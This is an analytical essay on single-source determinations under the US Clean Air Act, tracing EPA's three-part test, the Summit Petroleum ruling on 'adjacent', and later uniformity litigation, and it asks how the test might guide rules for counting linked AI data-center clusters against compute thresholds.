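# Single-source determinations under the US Clean Air Act as a model for counting linked AI data centers as one

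## What a single-source determination decides, and why compute rules face the same question

A single-source determination is a regulator's decision, under the US Clean Air Act, on whether several polluting units count as one source of air pollution or several. The Act puts its heaviest permitting duties on large sources and measures size in tons of pollutant per year, so the decision often determines whether a project needs a demanding permit or a light one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the federal rules, and state and local agencies issue most of the permits. The question has become pressing for companies that build AI data centers, since many of them now put gas-fired power plants beside the buildings. People who write rules on AI computing power face a similar question about when several data centers count as one.

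Suppose a company plans two generating units on neighboring plots. Each could emit 60 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and heavy regulatory duties apply to any source that could emit 100 tons or more. The company faces these duties if the regulator counts the units as one source, which could emit 120 tons, but not if it counts them as two, even though the units and their emissions are the same either way.

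The decision matters only within a certain range. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for what each unit could emit, and T for the threshold. Grouping the units changes the legal result only if

largest single e < T ≤ e₁ + e₂ + …

If the threshold is 250 tons, the two units avoid the duties whether the regulator counts them together or separately. If it is 50 tons, each unit is subject to the duties on its own. US air law uses all three thresholds (50, 100 and 250 tons), so the same two units could cause a long dispute in one county and none in the next.

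### Stationary sources, major sources and potential to emit

The Clean Air Act defines a stationary source as a building, structure, facility or installation that emits or may emit an air pollutant. A major source is a stationary source whose potential emissions reach a threshold. The threshold depends on the pollutant, the kind of plant and the local air quality.

| Where the threshold applies | Tons per year | What crossing it brings |
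|---|---|---|
| Areas with clean air | 100 for 28 listed types of plant; 250 for any other source | A permit before construction, the best available control technology, and an analysis showing that the plant will not push pollution past the area's limits |
| Areas that fail a federal air standard | 100 in general; 50 for nitrogen oxides or volatile organic compounds where ozone pollution is "serious", and less where it is worse | A permit before construction, the lowest achievable emission rate, and offsetting cuts by other polluters |
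| Hazardous air pollutants, in any area | 10 for one pollutant; 25 for all of them together | Stricter national standards, based on the maximum achievable control technology |

The program for areas with clean air is called Prevention of Significant Deterioration, or PSD. The control standards in the table treat cost differently. Under PSD, the permitting agency takes cost into account. In areas with bad air, a plant can't use cost as a reason to avoid a technology already proven on that type of source, according to a notice of intent to sue over data centers in San Antonio by two advocacy groups, Sierra Club and Public Citizen (2026). The thresholds are also set separately for each pollutant. San Antonio's ozone problem is "serious" but its carbon monoxide levels meet the standard, so the same plant there faces a threshold of 50 tons for nitrogen oxides and 250 for carbon monoxide.

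A source below every threshold usually needs only a minor-source permit from the state. For a developer, this differs from a major-source permit mainly in how long it takes. Nasi and Wussow (2026), in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, contrast the minor permit with a "multi-year" process for major sources. They are lawyers writing for companies that want the faster permit, and they advise those companies to pay close attention to siting, ownership structure and limits on potential emissions.

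A source's potential emissions, which the regulations call its "potential to emit", are the most pollution that the equipment could release given how it is built and meant to run, whatever it actually releases. Unless something restricts the plant, the regulator therefore assumes it runs at full output around the clock. EPA at first wanted to ignore pollution controls, even those built into the plant. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, overturned that reading in June 1979, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary of *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979). Potential emissions are now calculated after subtracting what the built-in controls remove.

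A legal limit on a plant's emissions also lowers its potential to emit. In the preamble to its August 1980 rule, EPA (1980) gives the example of a plant that could emit 700 tons of sulfur dioxide a year if it ran nonstop. The plant accepts a permit that caps it at 600 tons, which means running about 20 hours a day, and its potential to emit becomes 600 tons. It stays at 600 even though weak demand keeps actual emissions to 250 tons in the first year and 300 in each of the next two. EPA treats emergency generators more leniently, which matters to data centers because they keep large numbers of them for power cuts. *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, an EPA web page that collects guidance for developers, repeats a default assumption from 1995 that such a generator runs 500 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 6 percent.

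The 1980 rule counted a limit only if the federal government could enforce it. The D.C. Circuit later rejected that condition, but a limit still has to bind in practice, and parties often litigate whether particular limits are adequate.

The company with two 60-ton units therefore has a second way to avoid being treated as a major source. It could accept enforceable caps of 45 tons on each unit, and the pair would then total 90 tons and stay minor even as a single source. A single-source determination decides which units' emissions the regulator adds together, but the company can still limit how much each unit emits.

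### How the three-part test arose

Congress left the word "source" fairly open. In its 1978 regulations for the PSD program, EPA defined it broadly as any "structure, building, facility, equipment, installation, or operation (or combination thereof)" on contiguous or adjacent properties under the same ownership or control. Industry groups sued, fearing that the definition would let EPA regulate every productive enterprise, from mining and forestry to commercial trains and ships. EPA replied that it was prudent to "err on the side of inclusiveness".

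In its final opinion in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (December 1979, reproduced on Justia), the D.C. Circuit held that the Act's definition of a stationary source also governed the PSD program. EPA could use the four terms Congress had chosen (building, structure, facility and installation) but had to drop "equipment", "operation" and "combination thereof".

In an earlier case, *ASARCO v. EPA* (1978), the same court had refused to let EPA treat a combination of facilities as one source under a different program, which sets performance standards for new equipment. If that ruling had carried over, a regulator could never have counted the parts of a steel mill together. The judges avoided this result by relying on the text of the PSD provisions, where Congress had listed kinds of major facility and called fourteen of them "plants", such as steel mill plants and cement plants. They inferred that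 Congress had meant a whole plant to be able to count as one source.

The court therefore held that EPA could not group units merely because they touched and had one owner. The group also had to fit one of the four statutory words. But EPA had discretion to define those words broadly enough to cover a plant, and it should provide for grouping, where appropriate, "according to considerations such as proximity and ownership". The court also told EPA to give clear notice of whether a source could include "long-line" operations such as pipelines, railroads and transmission lines. Of the installations of the time, these most resemble data centers joined by a network, and they come up again in the dispute over the word "adjacent".

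EPA had meanwhile proposed to group activities only by proximity and control. In January 1980 it asked the public whether to add other factors, such as the functional relationship between activities. Many commenters objected to using only the two criteria, though not all for the same reason. Some thought the proposal would group too much together. They gave examples of activities that shared a site and an owner but that nobody would call one plant, such as a coal mine and the power station it feeds, a quarry and a cement works, or a refinery with a service station, a research laboratory and a pesticide factory. One group wanted EPA to combine activities only if they shared three digits of their industrial code, depended on or affected each other's processes, and had a raw material or product in common. Even then, an applicant could have kept the activities separate by showing that they had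 entirely separate effects on the air.

Other commenters thought the proposal too narrow and asked EPA to define a source by function instead of control. Some described a group of independent companies that planned to build a coal-burning power plant together and shut down the oil-burning plants at their separate factories nearby. These commenters wanted the old plants and the new one to count as a single source. Air law lets an operator offset increases in one part of a source with reductions in another if they happen at about the same time, a practice the *Alabama Power* court had approved for PSD. With the old plants inside the boundary, the new plant might have caused no net increase and so escaped review. Companies sometimes prefer a wider boundary, and some of the law on single sources comes from operators who asked for one.

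EPA kept proximity and control, declined to put function in place of control, and added an industrial code. The resulting definition, with a later exception for the activities of vessels, is still the federal one, as North Carolina DEQ's *Stationary Source Determinations*, a page from that state's environmental department, shows. A "building, structure, facility, or installation" means "all of the pollutant-emitting activities" that satisfy three requirements:

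- Industrial grouping: the activities "belong to the same industrial grouping", which means that they share a two-digit major group in the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), a government catalog of industries that dates in this version from 1972.
- Location: the activities "are located on one or more contiguous or adjacent properties".
- Common control: the activities "are under the control of the same person (or persons under common control)".

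Units count as one source only if they meet all three criteria. On its face, the two-digit industrial code separates several of the commenters' examples. Coal mining belongs to group 12 and electricity to group 49, and a refinery and a service station also fall in different groups. But the code is broad enough that it doesn't separate an aluminum smelter from an aluminum fabrication plant, a grouping one commenter had complained about, because smelting and rolling aluminum both belong to group 33, primary metals. EPA also treats a support facility, a unit that mainly serves another, as sharing the code of the unit it serves, so units with different codes can still be grouped together.

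EPA meant the three parts to approximate what it called a "common sense notion" of a plant. Litigants still appeal to the phrase, as Sierra Club and Public Citizen do in their San Antonio letter to argue that a data center and the power plant beside it are one source. The phrase echoes the first *Alabama Power* opinion, of June 1979, in which the judges accepted grouping by proximity and control because EPA had shown that it would not apply the words too literally.

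What EPA counted as a source also depended on the program's purpose. In clean areas the goal was to keep air from getting much worse, so it made sense to ask whether a whole plant's total emissions rose. In areas with bad air the goal was to reduce pollution, and the 1980 rule also counted each "identifiable piece of process equipment" as a source. A new furnace there could need a permit even if the plant offset the added emissions with cuts elsewhere. EPA dropped this stricter definition in 1981, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984). The three-part test also spread to the operating permits that major sources must hold once they are running, where federal regulations use the same three elements to define a major source (eCFR).

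Each element has led to disputes, and the most heated are over the word "adjacent". EPA long interpreted it to cover separate sites that worked together, until a federal appeals court rejected that interpretation in *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012).

### The same question for computing power

In AI, "compute" usually means computing power. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP measures the total work done, for example in training a model, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a machine can do per second. The first is like the tons a plant has emitted, and the second is like the rate at which it could emit them.

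Because chips differ in speed, people often count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and it performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on numbers stored in 16 bits. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The figure depends on the number format, since chips that are equal at 16 bits may differ at 8. Ten thousand H100s have a peak speed of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and 100 days at that speed would come to about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though real training runs stay well below the peak.

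A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule imposes duties, such as reporting or safety testing. Some thresholds apply to a training run. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the hardware among several buildings does nothing to that total, because the operations add up wherever the chips are. Other thresholds apply to a cluster, meaning a set of chips that a rule counts as one computing installation, and these measure capacity. Here the number of buildings may matter a great deal. Take a hypothetical rule with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents and a company with 6,000 at each of two sites:

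6,000 < 10,000 ≤ 6,000 + 6,000 = 12,000

The arithmetic is the same as for the two generating units. Neither site has any duties if the two are counted separately, but together they exceed the threshold by a fifth. If a fast enough network joins them, the company may be able to train one model on all 12,000 chips, which is presumably the sort of capacity the rule was meant to cover. A company could also split its chips this way without trying to avoid the rule, because one site could not get enough electricity.

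A rule on clusters needs to define when separate sites count as one, and existing legal definitions differ on this. The Clean Air Act test is a tempting model because regulators have applied it for more than four decades and its weak points are well known. Under a similar test, an AI company could use the same methods that Nasi and Wussow recommend to developers, such as moving a site a short distance away, putting it under a different owner, or keeping its capacity below the threshold.

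One difference affects almost everything else in the comparison. Two units that each emit 60 tons put 120 tons into the air whether or not anything connects them, but two clusters of 6,000 chips amount to a cluster of 12,000 only to the extent that they can share a workload. Distance is a fair guide to whether two smokestacks affect the same air, but a weaker guide to whether two data centers can work together.

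The single-source test applies to air emissions, and no regulator has used it to count chips. EPA's *Single Source Determination*, an index of the agency's letters and memoranda from 1979 to 2020, covers breweries, landfills, steel mills, an airport and military bases. It lists nothing on computing, though EPA warns that the collection may be incomplete. When air regulators deal with data centers, as in the permit disputes of 2026, they look at the engines and turbines that supply the power. A building with 100,000 AI chips, no generators and a connection to the public grid would emit almost nothing on site, so it would hardly count as a source under the Clean Air Act.

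## Adjacent as functionally connected: EPA's practice and Summit Petroleum v. EPA

For about thirty years, EPA applied the location part of the three-part single-source test partly by asking what the sites did for each other, as well as how far apart they were. This functional reading of "adjacent" came from letters that EPA officials wrote about particular plants, not from a rule.

### How function entered the test

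In the preamble to its 1980 rule, EPA said it was "unable to say precisely at this point how far apart activities must be" to count separately, and it left the matter to case-by-case judgment. According to *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, a memo by Idsal (2019), then acting head of EPA's air office, the agency did not mean in 1980 for a single source to include activities many miles apart, such as several sources along one pipeline or transmission line. That limit partly answered the *Alabama Power* court's question about long-line operations, but it left open whether two sites a few miles apart, run as one business and connected by a pipe, counted as one source.

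EPA also explained in the preamble why it had not made functional relationship a separate criterion. Judging how closely activities depended on each other would be "highly subjective" and would have drawn the agency into "numerous, fine-grained analyses". EPA instead used the industrial code as a rough proxy for functional connection that anyone could look up.

EPA's enforcement staff had already begun to consider function by then. In EPA's *Shell Oil Company Wilmington Complex Specification of "Source"* (1980), a May memo, Edward Reich, the director of the division that enforced the rules for stationary sources, counted two sections of a Shell refinery in California as one source. They were about 1.8 miles apart, but twenty pipelines carried half-finished products between them, and Shell managed them as a single refinery. In June 1981, less than eleven months after the new rule, Reich concluded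 that two General Motors operations about a mile apart were adjacent. A dedicated railroad line connected them, and together they produced one line of cars. He called them "functionally equivalent" to a source. Evidently he did not think the 1980 rule prevented EPA from considering function.

Later letters covered longer distances. Suhrheinrich (2012), in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA*, listed many of them when he wrote the appeals court's opinion. Arranged by distance, they look like this:

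| Miles apart | Sites and year of EPA's letter | What linked them | EPA's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Two bulk gasoline terminals, 1999 | Nothing functional | Separate sources |
| 1 | Two General Motors operations, 1981 | Dedicated railroad; one line of cars | One source |
| 1.8 | Two sections of a Shell refinery, 1980 | Twenty pipelines; neither made products independently | One source |
| 3 | Facilities in Minnesota, 2010 | Daily transport of materials, with no physical connection | One source |
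| 3.7 | Two Acme Steel mills, 1998 | Interdependent operations; a history as one source | One source |
| 6 | A brewery and a landfarm in Colorado, 1996 | The landfarm was integral to the brewery | One source |
| 21.5 | A pump station and a minerals plant on the Great Salt Lake, 1997 | A channel carrying raw materials; a support relationship | One source |
| 35 to 40 | A sodium bicarbonate mine and its processing plant, 1999 | A pipeline | Distance alone did not rule out one source |

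Lake Calumet, several landfills, an interstate highway and a river separated the two Acme mills. EPA nevertheless described the sites as being in "close proximity", and also cited their interdependence and their past treatment as one source. That past treatment mattered because a company that has offset emissions increases at one mill with cuts at the other has already claimed that the two are a single source, and EPA did not want it to split them later by re-examining their locations.

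The Colorado case concerned an Anheuser-Busch brewery and a landfarm, which is land where soil breaks down waste. The landfarm served the brewery, but the two did not exchange half-finished products as Shell's refinery sections did. EPA still considered them adjacent at six miles apart. At the Great Salt Lake, the pump station fed raw material through a channel to the production site on the opposite side of the lake, 21.5 miles away. That distance would be hard to call "nearby" in ordinary speech, so EPA must have relied almost entirely on the link between the sites.

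EPA's index of determinations lists Richard Long, of the regional office in Denver, as the author of the two letters with the longest distances, the Great Salt Lake letter and the letter on the sodium bicarbonate mine. EPA's national air-quality planning office had sent him the 1996 brewery determination as a reply, so he had a precedent at six miles when he decided the case at 21.5 miles. In the 1999 letter on the mine, he wrote that adjacency depended on the "common sense" notion of a source and on the functional relationship, and was not simply a matter of distance. EPA used nearly the same sentence ten years later in a letter to Summit Petroleum.

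EPA also tried to define a functional link. In a 2001 determination about an oil platform off Alaska and an onshore production facility, it suggested asking whether a company had sited its facilities so that they could work together, whether materials and people regularly moved between them, and whether the facilities split one production process.

Suhrheinrich compiled his list to show how often EPA had relied on function, so it is not a fair sample of the agency's decisions and doesn't show how many distant sites EPA treated as separate. But the gasoline terminals at the top of the table show that EPA also used function to separate sites. They were less than a mile apart, closer than any of the pairs that EPA joined, and the agency separated them because neither did anything for the other.

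### The memos of 2007 and 2009

The functional reading is hard to apply to oil and gas fields, because pipelines connect almost everything in them. On January 12, 2007, William Wehrum, then acting head of EPA's air office, issued a memo for that industry alone. He told permitting agencies to first identify the sources at each surface site, meaning the ground on which the equipment stands. They should then combine only sources that were under common control and close to each other. Sites were close if they were next to each other or a short distance apart, for example across a highway or a city block. Wehrum thought it unreasonable to combine wells spread over a large area with the processing plant downstream. He called proximity the "most informative factor" and repeated the 1980 concern that questions about operational dependence would lead to fine-grained analysis.

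Gina McCarthy, who ran the air office under the next administration, withdrew the memo on September 22, 2009, and put oil and gas back under the same approach as every other industry. She told agencies to "rely foremost on the three regulatory criteria". Proximity could still be the "overwhelming factor" in some cases, but an agency could conclude this only after examining whether other factors were relevant. Neither memo was binding, and both officials left decisions to case-by-case judgment.

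Summit Petroleum's request for a determination was pending the whole time.

### Summit's wells and plant

Summit owned a plant at Rosebush, Michigan, that "sweetened" the "sour" natural gas from the surrounding field, removing hydrogen sulfide to make it usable. About 100 wells supplied the plant. They were scattered over some 43 square miles, the nearest 500 feet from the plant and the farthest eight miles away. Summit owned the wells and the underground pipelines that ran from each of them to the plant, but not the land in between, and no well site shared a boundary with the plant or with another well site. Flares burned off waste gas to relieve pressure. The nearest was about half a mile from the plant and the rest were over a mile away.

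The plant could emit just under 100 tons a year of the pollutants at issue, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. A source that could emit 100 tons needs an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act. Each well and flare could emit much less. But the plant and any single well together could emit more than 100 tons of sulfur dioxide, so counting even one well with the plant made it a major source. A Title V permit collects the limits that already apply and adds monitoring, reporting and a compliance schedule, but it sets no new pollution controls.

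Most of the operation lay on the Isabella Reservation of the Saginaw Chippewa tribe, where Michigan had no authority to run its federally approved air program, so EPA had to make the determination. Summit and the state's environmental department asked for one in January 2005. In April 2007 EPA replied that it could not yet decide. It believed the sites met the common sense notion of a plant, since the wells supplied the gas, but under the Wehrum memo proximity was the most informative factor. It asked for a map and a process diagram. Summit sent them a year later and pointed out that much more than a highway or a city block separated its wells from the plant.

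On September 8, 2009, EPA determined that the plant and the wells were a single source, and its only explanation was a reference to its earlier letters. The Wehrum memo was still in force, and McCarthy withdrew it two weeks later. Summit went to court, the parties put the case on hold while they exchanged more information, and EPA sent its final letter on October 18, 2010. In the letter, EPA said that it had never set a distance at which sites stop being adjacent, and that it had historically looked at how the facilities were related and how much they depended on each other. It said that the plant, wells and flares "together produced a single product", and that Summit had not shown that they were anything other than "truly interdependent". The court wrote that EPA had found the facilities adjacent because they were "truly interrelated".

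### The majority's argument

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, ruled for Summit by two votes to one. Nobody disputed that Summit controlled all the units, that the units shared an industrial group, or that the properties did not touch. The only question was whether the properties were "adjacent".

EPA's freedom to interpret "adjacent" depended on whether the word was ambiguous. Under the Supreme Court's *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a court had to accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation unless the reading was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the text. If the regulation was clear, the agency got no deference. Suhrheinrich, joined by Judge Clay, therefore set out to show that "adjacent" was clear.

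Suhrheinrich began with three dictionaries, which defined "adjacent" as close to, next to, or not distant. None mentioned function, and EPA could not cite one that did. The agency replied that the definitions were correct but incomplete, because distance means little without context. A mile is close if you are driving it and far if you are trying to throw a softball. Suhrheinrich granted that context sets the scale, so that two states can be adjacent on a map of the country and two houses adjacent in a neighborhood, but the question was still geographic in both cases. Two sites may be near enough for some activity to take place between them, but they are the same distance apart whether or not it does.

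This seems right as an answer to the view that function can replace distance, but it works less well against the claim that function helps set the scale. A dictionary can't settle whether to judge eight miles against a city block or a gas field. In *United States v. St. Anthony Railroad Co.* (1904), which both sides cited, the Supreme Court described the word "adjacent" as "frequently uncertain and relative" and thought it might extend further next to a large object than next to a small one. The *Summit* majority took this to mean that any uncertainty was purely physical. That would favor Summit if the objects are individual well sites, which are small. If the object is the whole 43-square-mile field, the gaps inside it look modest. But the main reason to treat the field as one object is that its parts work together, so the choice of scale depends on function.

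The etymology adds little. Suhrheinrich traced "adjacent" to parts meaning "to" and "throw", so that adjacent things have been thrown down in relation to one another in space. This agrees with the dictionaries, but nobody had claimed that "adjacent" was not a spatial word, and its origin doesn't settle how close things must be to count as adjacent.

The case law Suhrheinrich relied on was weaker than it looked. Apart from *St. Anthony*, he cited two trial-court rulings that tied "adjacent" to physical proximity, one of them from the Massachusetts Land Court. He gave most weight to *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), in which the Supreme Court considered whether federal water law covered wetlands 11 to 20 miles from navigable water. According to that opinion, "adjacent" was "not ambiguous between 'physically abutting' and merely 'nearby'". Suhrheinrich adapted the sentence, replacing "physically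 abutting" with "physically proximate" and "nearby" with "functionally related".

The majority's reliance on *Rapanos* has two problems. First, as the dissenting judge pointed out, the majority left out words that limited the quoted sentence to the way the Court had used "adjacent" in one earlier wetlands case. Second, the *Rapanos* reading doesn't fit the air rule. If "adjacent" meant "abutting", the phrase "contiguous or adjacent" would be redundant, and Summit would have won outright, because everyone agreed that its sites did not touch. The majority instead sent the case back for a decision on nearness, so it can't have adopted the *Rapanos* meaning.

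EPA also argued that its reading deserved extra respect because the agency had held it for so long. Suhrheinrich accepted the history, and compiled the list of letters to show it. But he ruled that a reading that contradicts a clear text is wrong however long an agency has kept to it, writing that "a longstanding error is still an error". This follows if the text is clear, but it doesn't help show that the text is clear.

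Suhrheinrich argued that EPA would lose even if "adjacent" were ambiguous, because its reading conflicted with the history of its own rule. In 1980 the agency had considered a functional criterion alongside proximity and control, which it would have had no reason to do if proximity already included function. It had rejected the criterion as subjective and burdensome, without suggesting that it might use function in another part of the test. It had then brought the criterion back without the public notice and comment required to change a regulation.

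This is a better argument than the one from *Rapanos*, though it has a gap. The criterion that EPA rejected would have required activities to be functionally related as well as near each other and under common control. In most of its letters EPA instead used function to include sites that distance might have excluded, and declining to require a functional link doesn't rule out considering one. Still, the reasons that EPA gave in 1980 apply to both uses, because an official who weighs functional links in order to stretch "adjacent" must make the same subjective judgments. The letter on the gasoline terminals is the hardest to reconcile with the preamble, because EPA separated two neighboring sites for lack of a functional link and so imposed the requirement it had rejected. The remark about sources many miles apart on one pipeline also counts against a determination that included wells up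 to eight miles away, although EPA may have been thinking of long-distance transmission rather than pipes inside one production process.

Finally, Suhrheinrich argued that EPA's position conflicted with its own memos. He was plainly right about Wehrum's. He also claimed McCarthy's memo as support, because she had told agencies to apply the three regulatory criteria and had conceded that proximity might be decisive. If anything, he thought, she had cautioned against extra factors. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of her memo. As Idsal quotes it, McCarthy would let proximity decide a case only after "examining whether other factors are relevant to the analysis".

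### Judge Moore's dissent

Judge Karen Nelson Moore thought the majority had answered a claim EPA never made, that sites are adjacent simply because they work together. EPA's position was that "adjacent" means physically close but doesn't specify how close, and that a functional link can help decide whether a given distance is close enough. On that view, the word is ambiguous about how close sites must be, which was the question in the case, and *Auer* required the court to defer to EPA.

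She found support in the record. EPA had asked for a map and for the potential emissions of every unit within a mile of the plant, and in its final letter it noted that "a dozen or more" wells appeared to lie within that radius. If the agency had considered only function, it could have decided the case in April 2007, when it already believed that the wells and the plant worked together.

Moore describes EPA's legal position more accurately than Suhrheinrich does, but the agency's practice was looser than its position. EPA grouped Summit's most distant wells with the plant along with the nearest ones, and the reasons reported in the opinions concern interdependence, not why eight miles should count as close. Moore accepted that some distances would be too great even for interrelated sites, but she gave no example and did not discuss the letters on sites 21.5 miles and 35 to 40 miles apart.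 If a pipeline can make a mine adjacent to a plant 35 miles away, it is hard to see what the requirement of closeness still excludes.

She also explained that function might be evidence of closeness because two properties that house only parts of one operation are likely to be near each other. That inference is reasonable for a factory that sends parts across the road by truck, but poor for gas, which a pipeline can carry for miles.

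Moore's most literal argument used the majority's own dictionaries. One sense of "adjacent" is "immediately preceding or following", and each unit in Summit's operation follows another along a pipe, so the units are "next to" each other along that connection. But the regulation requires the activities to be on adjacent properties, and gas flowing between two pieces of land doesn't make them adjacent. Moore replied that the pipeline connected the properties too. In a footnote, she added that the underground gas field extended beyond the individual parcels, so the places from which the wells drew their gas were actually contiguous, though EPA had not relied on this point.

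Moore's strongest argument concerned *Rapanos*. She restored the missing words and pointed out that the justices had settled on "abutting" by considering the purpose of the water statute. Only a wetland that touches a body of water raises the problem of where the water ends. The case therefore shows that the purpose of an adjacency decision can affect what "adjacent" means, which the majority denied when it called function irrelevant. In air law the purpose is to decide what counts as a major source, and Moore thought Congress had left that kind of judgment to the expert agency. *Chevron*, the best-known case on deference to agencies, had concerned EPA's definition of a stationary source.

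She read the 1980 preamble more narrowly. In her view, EPA had refused to add function as "another abstract factor" that every determination in every industry would have to address, but had not ruled out considering it in a particular case. EPA did so within a year, in the General Motors memo. She also drew on the idea of a common sense plant. Gas producers may have to spread out activities that another industry would put inside one building, so looking at how the sites work together helps identify the plant. The majority accepted the industry's reply that EPA had meant the phrase to limit grouping, not enlarge it. Both readings have a basis in the origins of the test, which had to let a whole plant count as one source without grouping too much.

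### What the court ordered

The court vacated (canceled) EPA's determination and sent the matter back for EPA to decide whether the plant and the wells were close enough to be "adjacent" in the ordinary, physical sense. The court did not rule that they were separate sources or say what distance would be too great. Moore noted at the end of her dissent that EPA remained free to reach the same result on the grounds the majority allowed.

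The nearest well was 500 feet from the plant, and one well was enough to push sulfur dioxide past 100 tons. EPA could have left out the wells eight miles away, found a single nearby well adjacent, and still required a permit for a major source, though the permit would have covered fewer units. The choice between the functional and the physical reading decided how far the source extended. Whether Summit needed a permit under the physical reading depended on whether the closest wells were adjacent, which nobody had yet decided.

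### What the word means and whether function is a good criterion

Both opinions in *Summit* tend to conflate what "adjacent" means in the existing regulation with whether a regulator ought to use functional links to decide what belongs to a source. One can consistently think that "adjacent" means near and that function would be a good criterion, in which case the remedy is to amend the rule. Wehrum's memo comes close to the reverse position. Moore observed that Wehrum had given policy reasons for stressing distance, not an argument about the word, and that he would not have called proximity the "most informative" factor if he had thought it the only one.

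The majority's holding answers the first question, and I think mostly correctly, since EPA's letters had gone well beyond anything that "near" could cover.

 The second question needs different evidence, and much of what the two sides offered as arguments about meaning really belongs here.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, told the court that the functional test was unpredictable. It argued that the test had no clear limit, because nearly every facility in the industry connects to others by pipeline, and that a company would need a new determination whenever it added or removed a well. It also pointed to the case itself, in which EPA took nearly five years to reach its first determination and almost six to send its final letter, with at least 25 conference calls and "a small mountain of paper". Suhrheinrich found this particularly striking because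 EPA had predicted this burden in 1980.

Moore replied that the functional question had been easy. Every well supplied only Summit's plant, the plant took gas from nowhere else, and Summit never claimed otherwise. EPA had regarded the sites as interrelated since its first letter. The exchange that followed was largely about distance and whether the Wehrum memo still applied. Moore has the stronger argument here, and the delay in *Summit* is poor evidence that functional links are slow to assess. *Summit* is also an unusually clear case. A well that sold half its gas to another plant would have raised the question of how much dependence is enough, which EPA didn't answer in its letters.

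A test based only on distance can also be laborious if it has no fixed limit. Moore estimated that EPA would now need to make more than 100 separate judgments about Summit's wells. If EPA had to compare the wells with one another too, 100 wells and a plant would make 5,050 pairs. It would also have to decide whether nearness passes along a chain, so that a well next to a well next to the plant belongs to the plant's source. A fixed limit would make each comparison trivial, but EPA declined to set one in 1980.

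She also worried that, under the majority's reading, an operator could "gerrymander its way out" of Title V by spacing out its wells or leaving the land between them to others. The risk varies by industry. Gas producers told the court that they often have little say over where their equipment goes, while a manufacturer choosing a site for a second factory has much more. A test based on functional links can also be evaded, since a company can buy from a second supplier or split a production line.

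EPA's letters raise a further problem that neither opinion addresses. EPA used one phrase, functional interrelatedness, for an exchange of half-finished products, a shared production schedule, waste disposal, a supply of raw material and daily deliveries. These links have little in common except that one site is useful to another, as is true at most companies with two sites. They also don't directly affect air quality. Sulfur dioxide from a well has the same effect whether the gas goes to Summit's plant or to someone else's. The argument for considering function in air law is that a plant is a unit of business activity and its owner shouldn't escape a permit by spreading it out.

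The majority's reasoning did not bar EPA from adding functional connection to the definition through public notice and comment. Such a rule would have to specify which links count, how strong they must be and how far they can reach, all of which EPA's letters had left to be decided case by case.

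## Adjacent as physically near: the rules and rulings after Summit

The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Summit Petroleum* bound EPA only in the circuit's four states (Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee), where "adjacent" now meant physically near. It left open what EPA should do in the rest of the country, and the agency took seven years to settle on an answer.

### The 2012 memo and the fight over uniformity

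EPA asked the Sixth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused. On December 21, 2012, the director of EPA's air-quality planning office told the agency's regional offices in *Applicability of the Summit Decision* (Page 2012) that EPA could no longer consider functional links when it judged adjacency in the Sixth Circuit's states. Everywhere else, the agency would keep weighing both distance and interrelatedness, as it had for more than three decades.

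Lawyers call this practice intercircuit nonacquiescence. The agency follows an adverse ruling within the court's jurisdiction and keeps its own view elsewhere, hoping other courts will agree. For air permits, this meant that two identical gas fields could need different permits because they were in different states.

An industry group, the National Environmental Development Association's Clean Air Project (NEDACAP), challenged the memo in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that facilities in the Sixth Circuit now had a competitive advantage over its members elsewhere, and the judges accepted this as an injury that entitled the group to sue, according to Justia's summary of *Nat'l Env. Dev. Assoc. v. EPA* (2014). EPA argued that the suit was premature because nobody knew how individual permit decisions would turn out. The judges found that the question was purely legal and saw no reason to wait,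 the National Law Review reported.

On May 30, 2014, the court struck the memo down on narrow grounds. EPA's "regional consistency" regulations committed it to "fair and uniform application" of its criteria by all its regional offices. The judges held that these regulations required EPA to respond to *Summit* by removing the inconsistency between regions, but the memo preserved it. According to Holland & Knight's (2014) summary of the ruling, EPA could not use the nonacquiescence doctrine to ignore the plain language of its own regulations.

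The judges did not decide whether the Clean Air Act itself required uniformity, or what "adjacent" meant. But EPA had to apply one reading everywhere, and it could not apply the functional reading in four states. Unless it changed one of the regulations, it could consider only physical nearness. An article on JD Supra concluded that EPA could no longer consider interrelatedness in its permitting decisions at all, which was roughly right about the agency's position at the time but too broad as a statement of the holding.

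The court had suggested that EPA could revise the consistency regulations, and EPA did so in August 2016. EPA (2016) traced its August 2015 proposal directly to the 2014 ruling. Under the final text, only Supreme Court rulings and D.C. Circuit rulings on nationally applicable EPA actions automatically apply nationwide. EPA no longer has to adjust national policy after a regional court rules against it. A regional office no longer needs headquarters' approval to depart from national policy when it must do so to obey such a court.

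NEDACAP sued again, joined by the American Petroleum Institute and another industry group, this time arguing that the Clean Air Act required uniformity regardless of EPA's regulations. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in June 2018. Edwards (2018), in *National Environmental Development Association's Clean Air Project v. Environmental Protection Agency*, pointed out that the Act's uniformity clause concerns powers that the head of EPA delegates to regional officials. The head of EPA has no power to disobey a court, so a regional office that obeys one is not using a delegated power.

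Edwards also relied on how Congress divided Clean Air Act lawsuits among the courts. Challenges to national EPA actions go to the D.C. Circuit, and most challenges to local ones go to the regional appeals courts, so Congress must have expected the regional courts to disagree sometimes. If each regional ruling bound EPA nationwide, the first court to reach a question would set national policy, and a second court that disagreed would force EPA to change it. NEDACAP had no good answer to this and had conceded that the Act allows courts to reach different results in different places.

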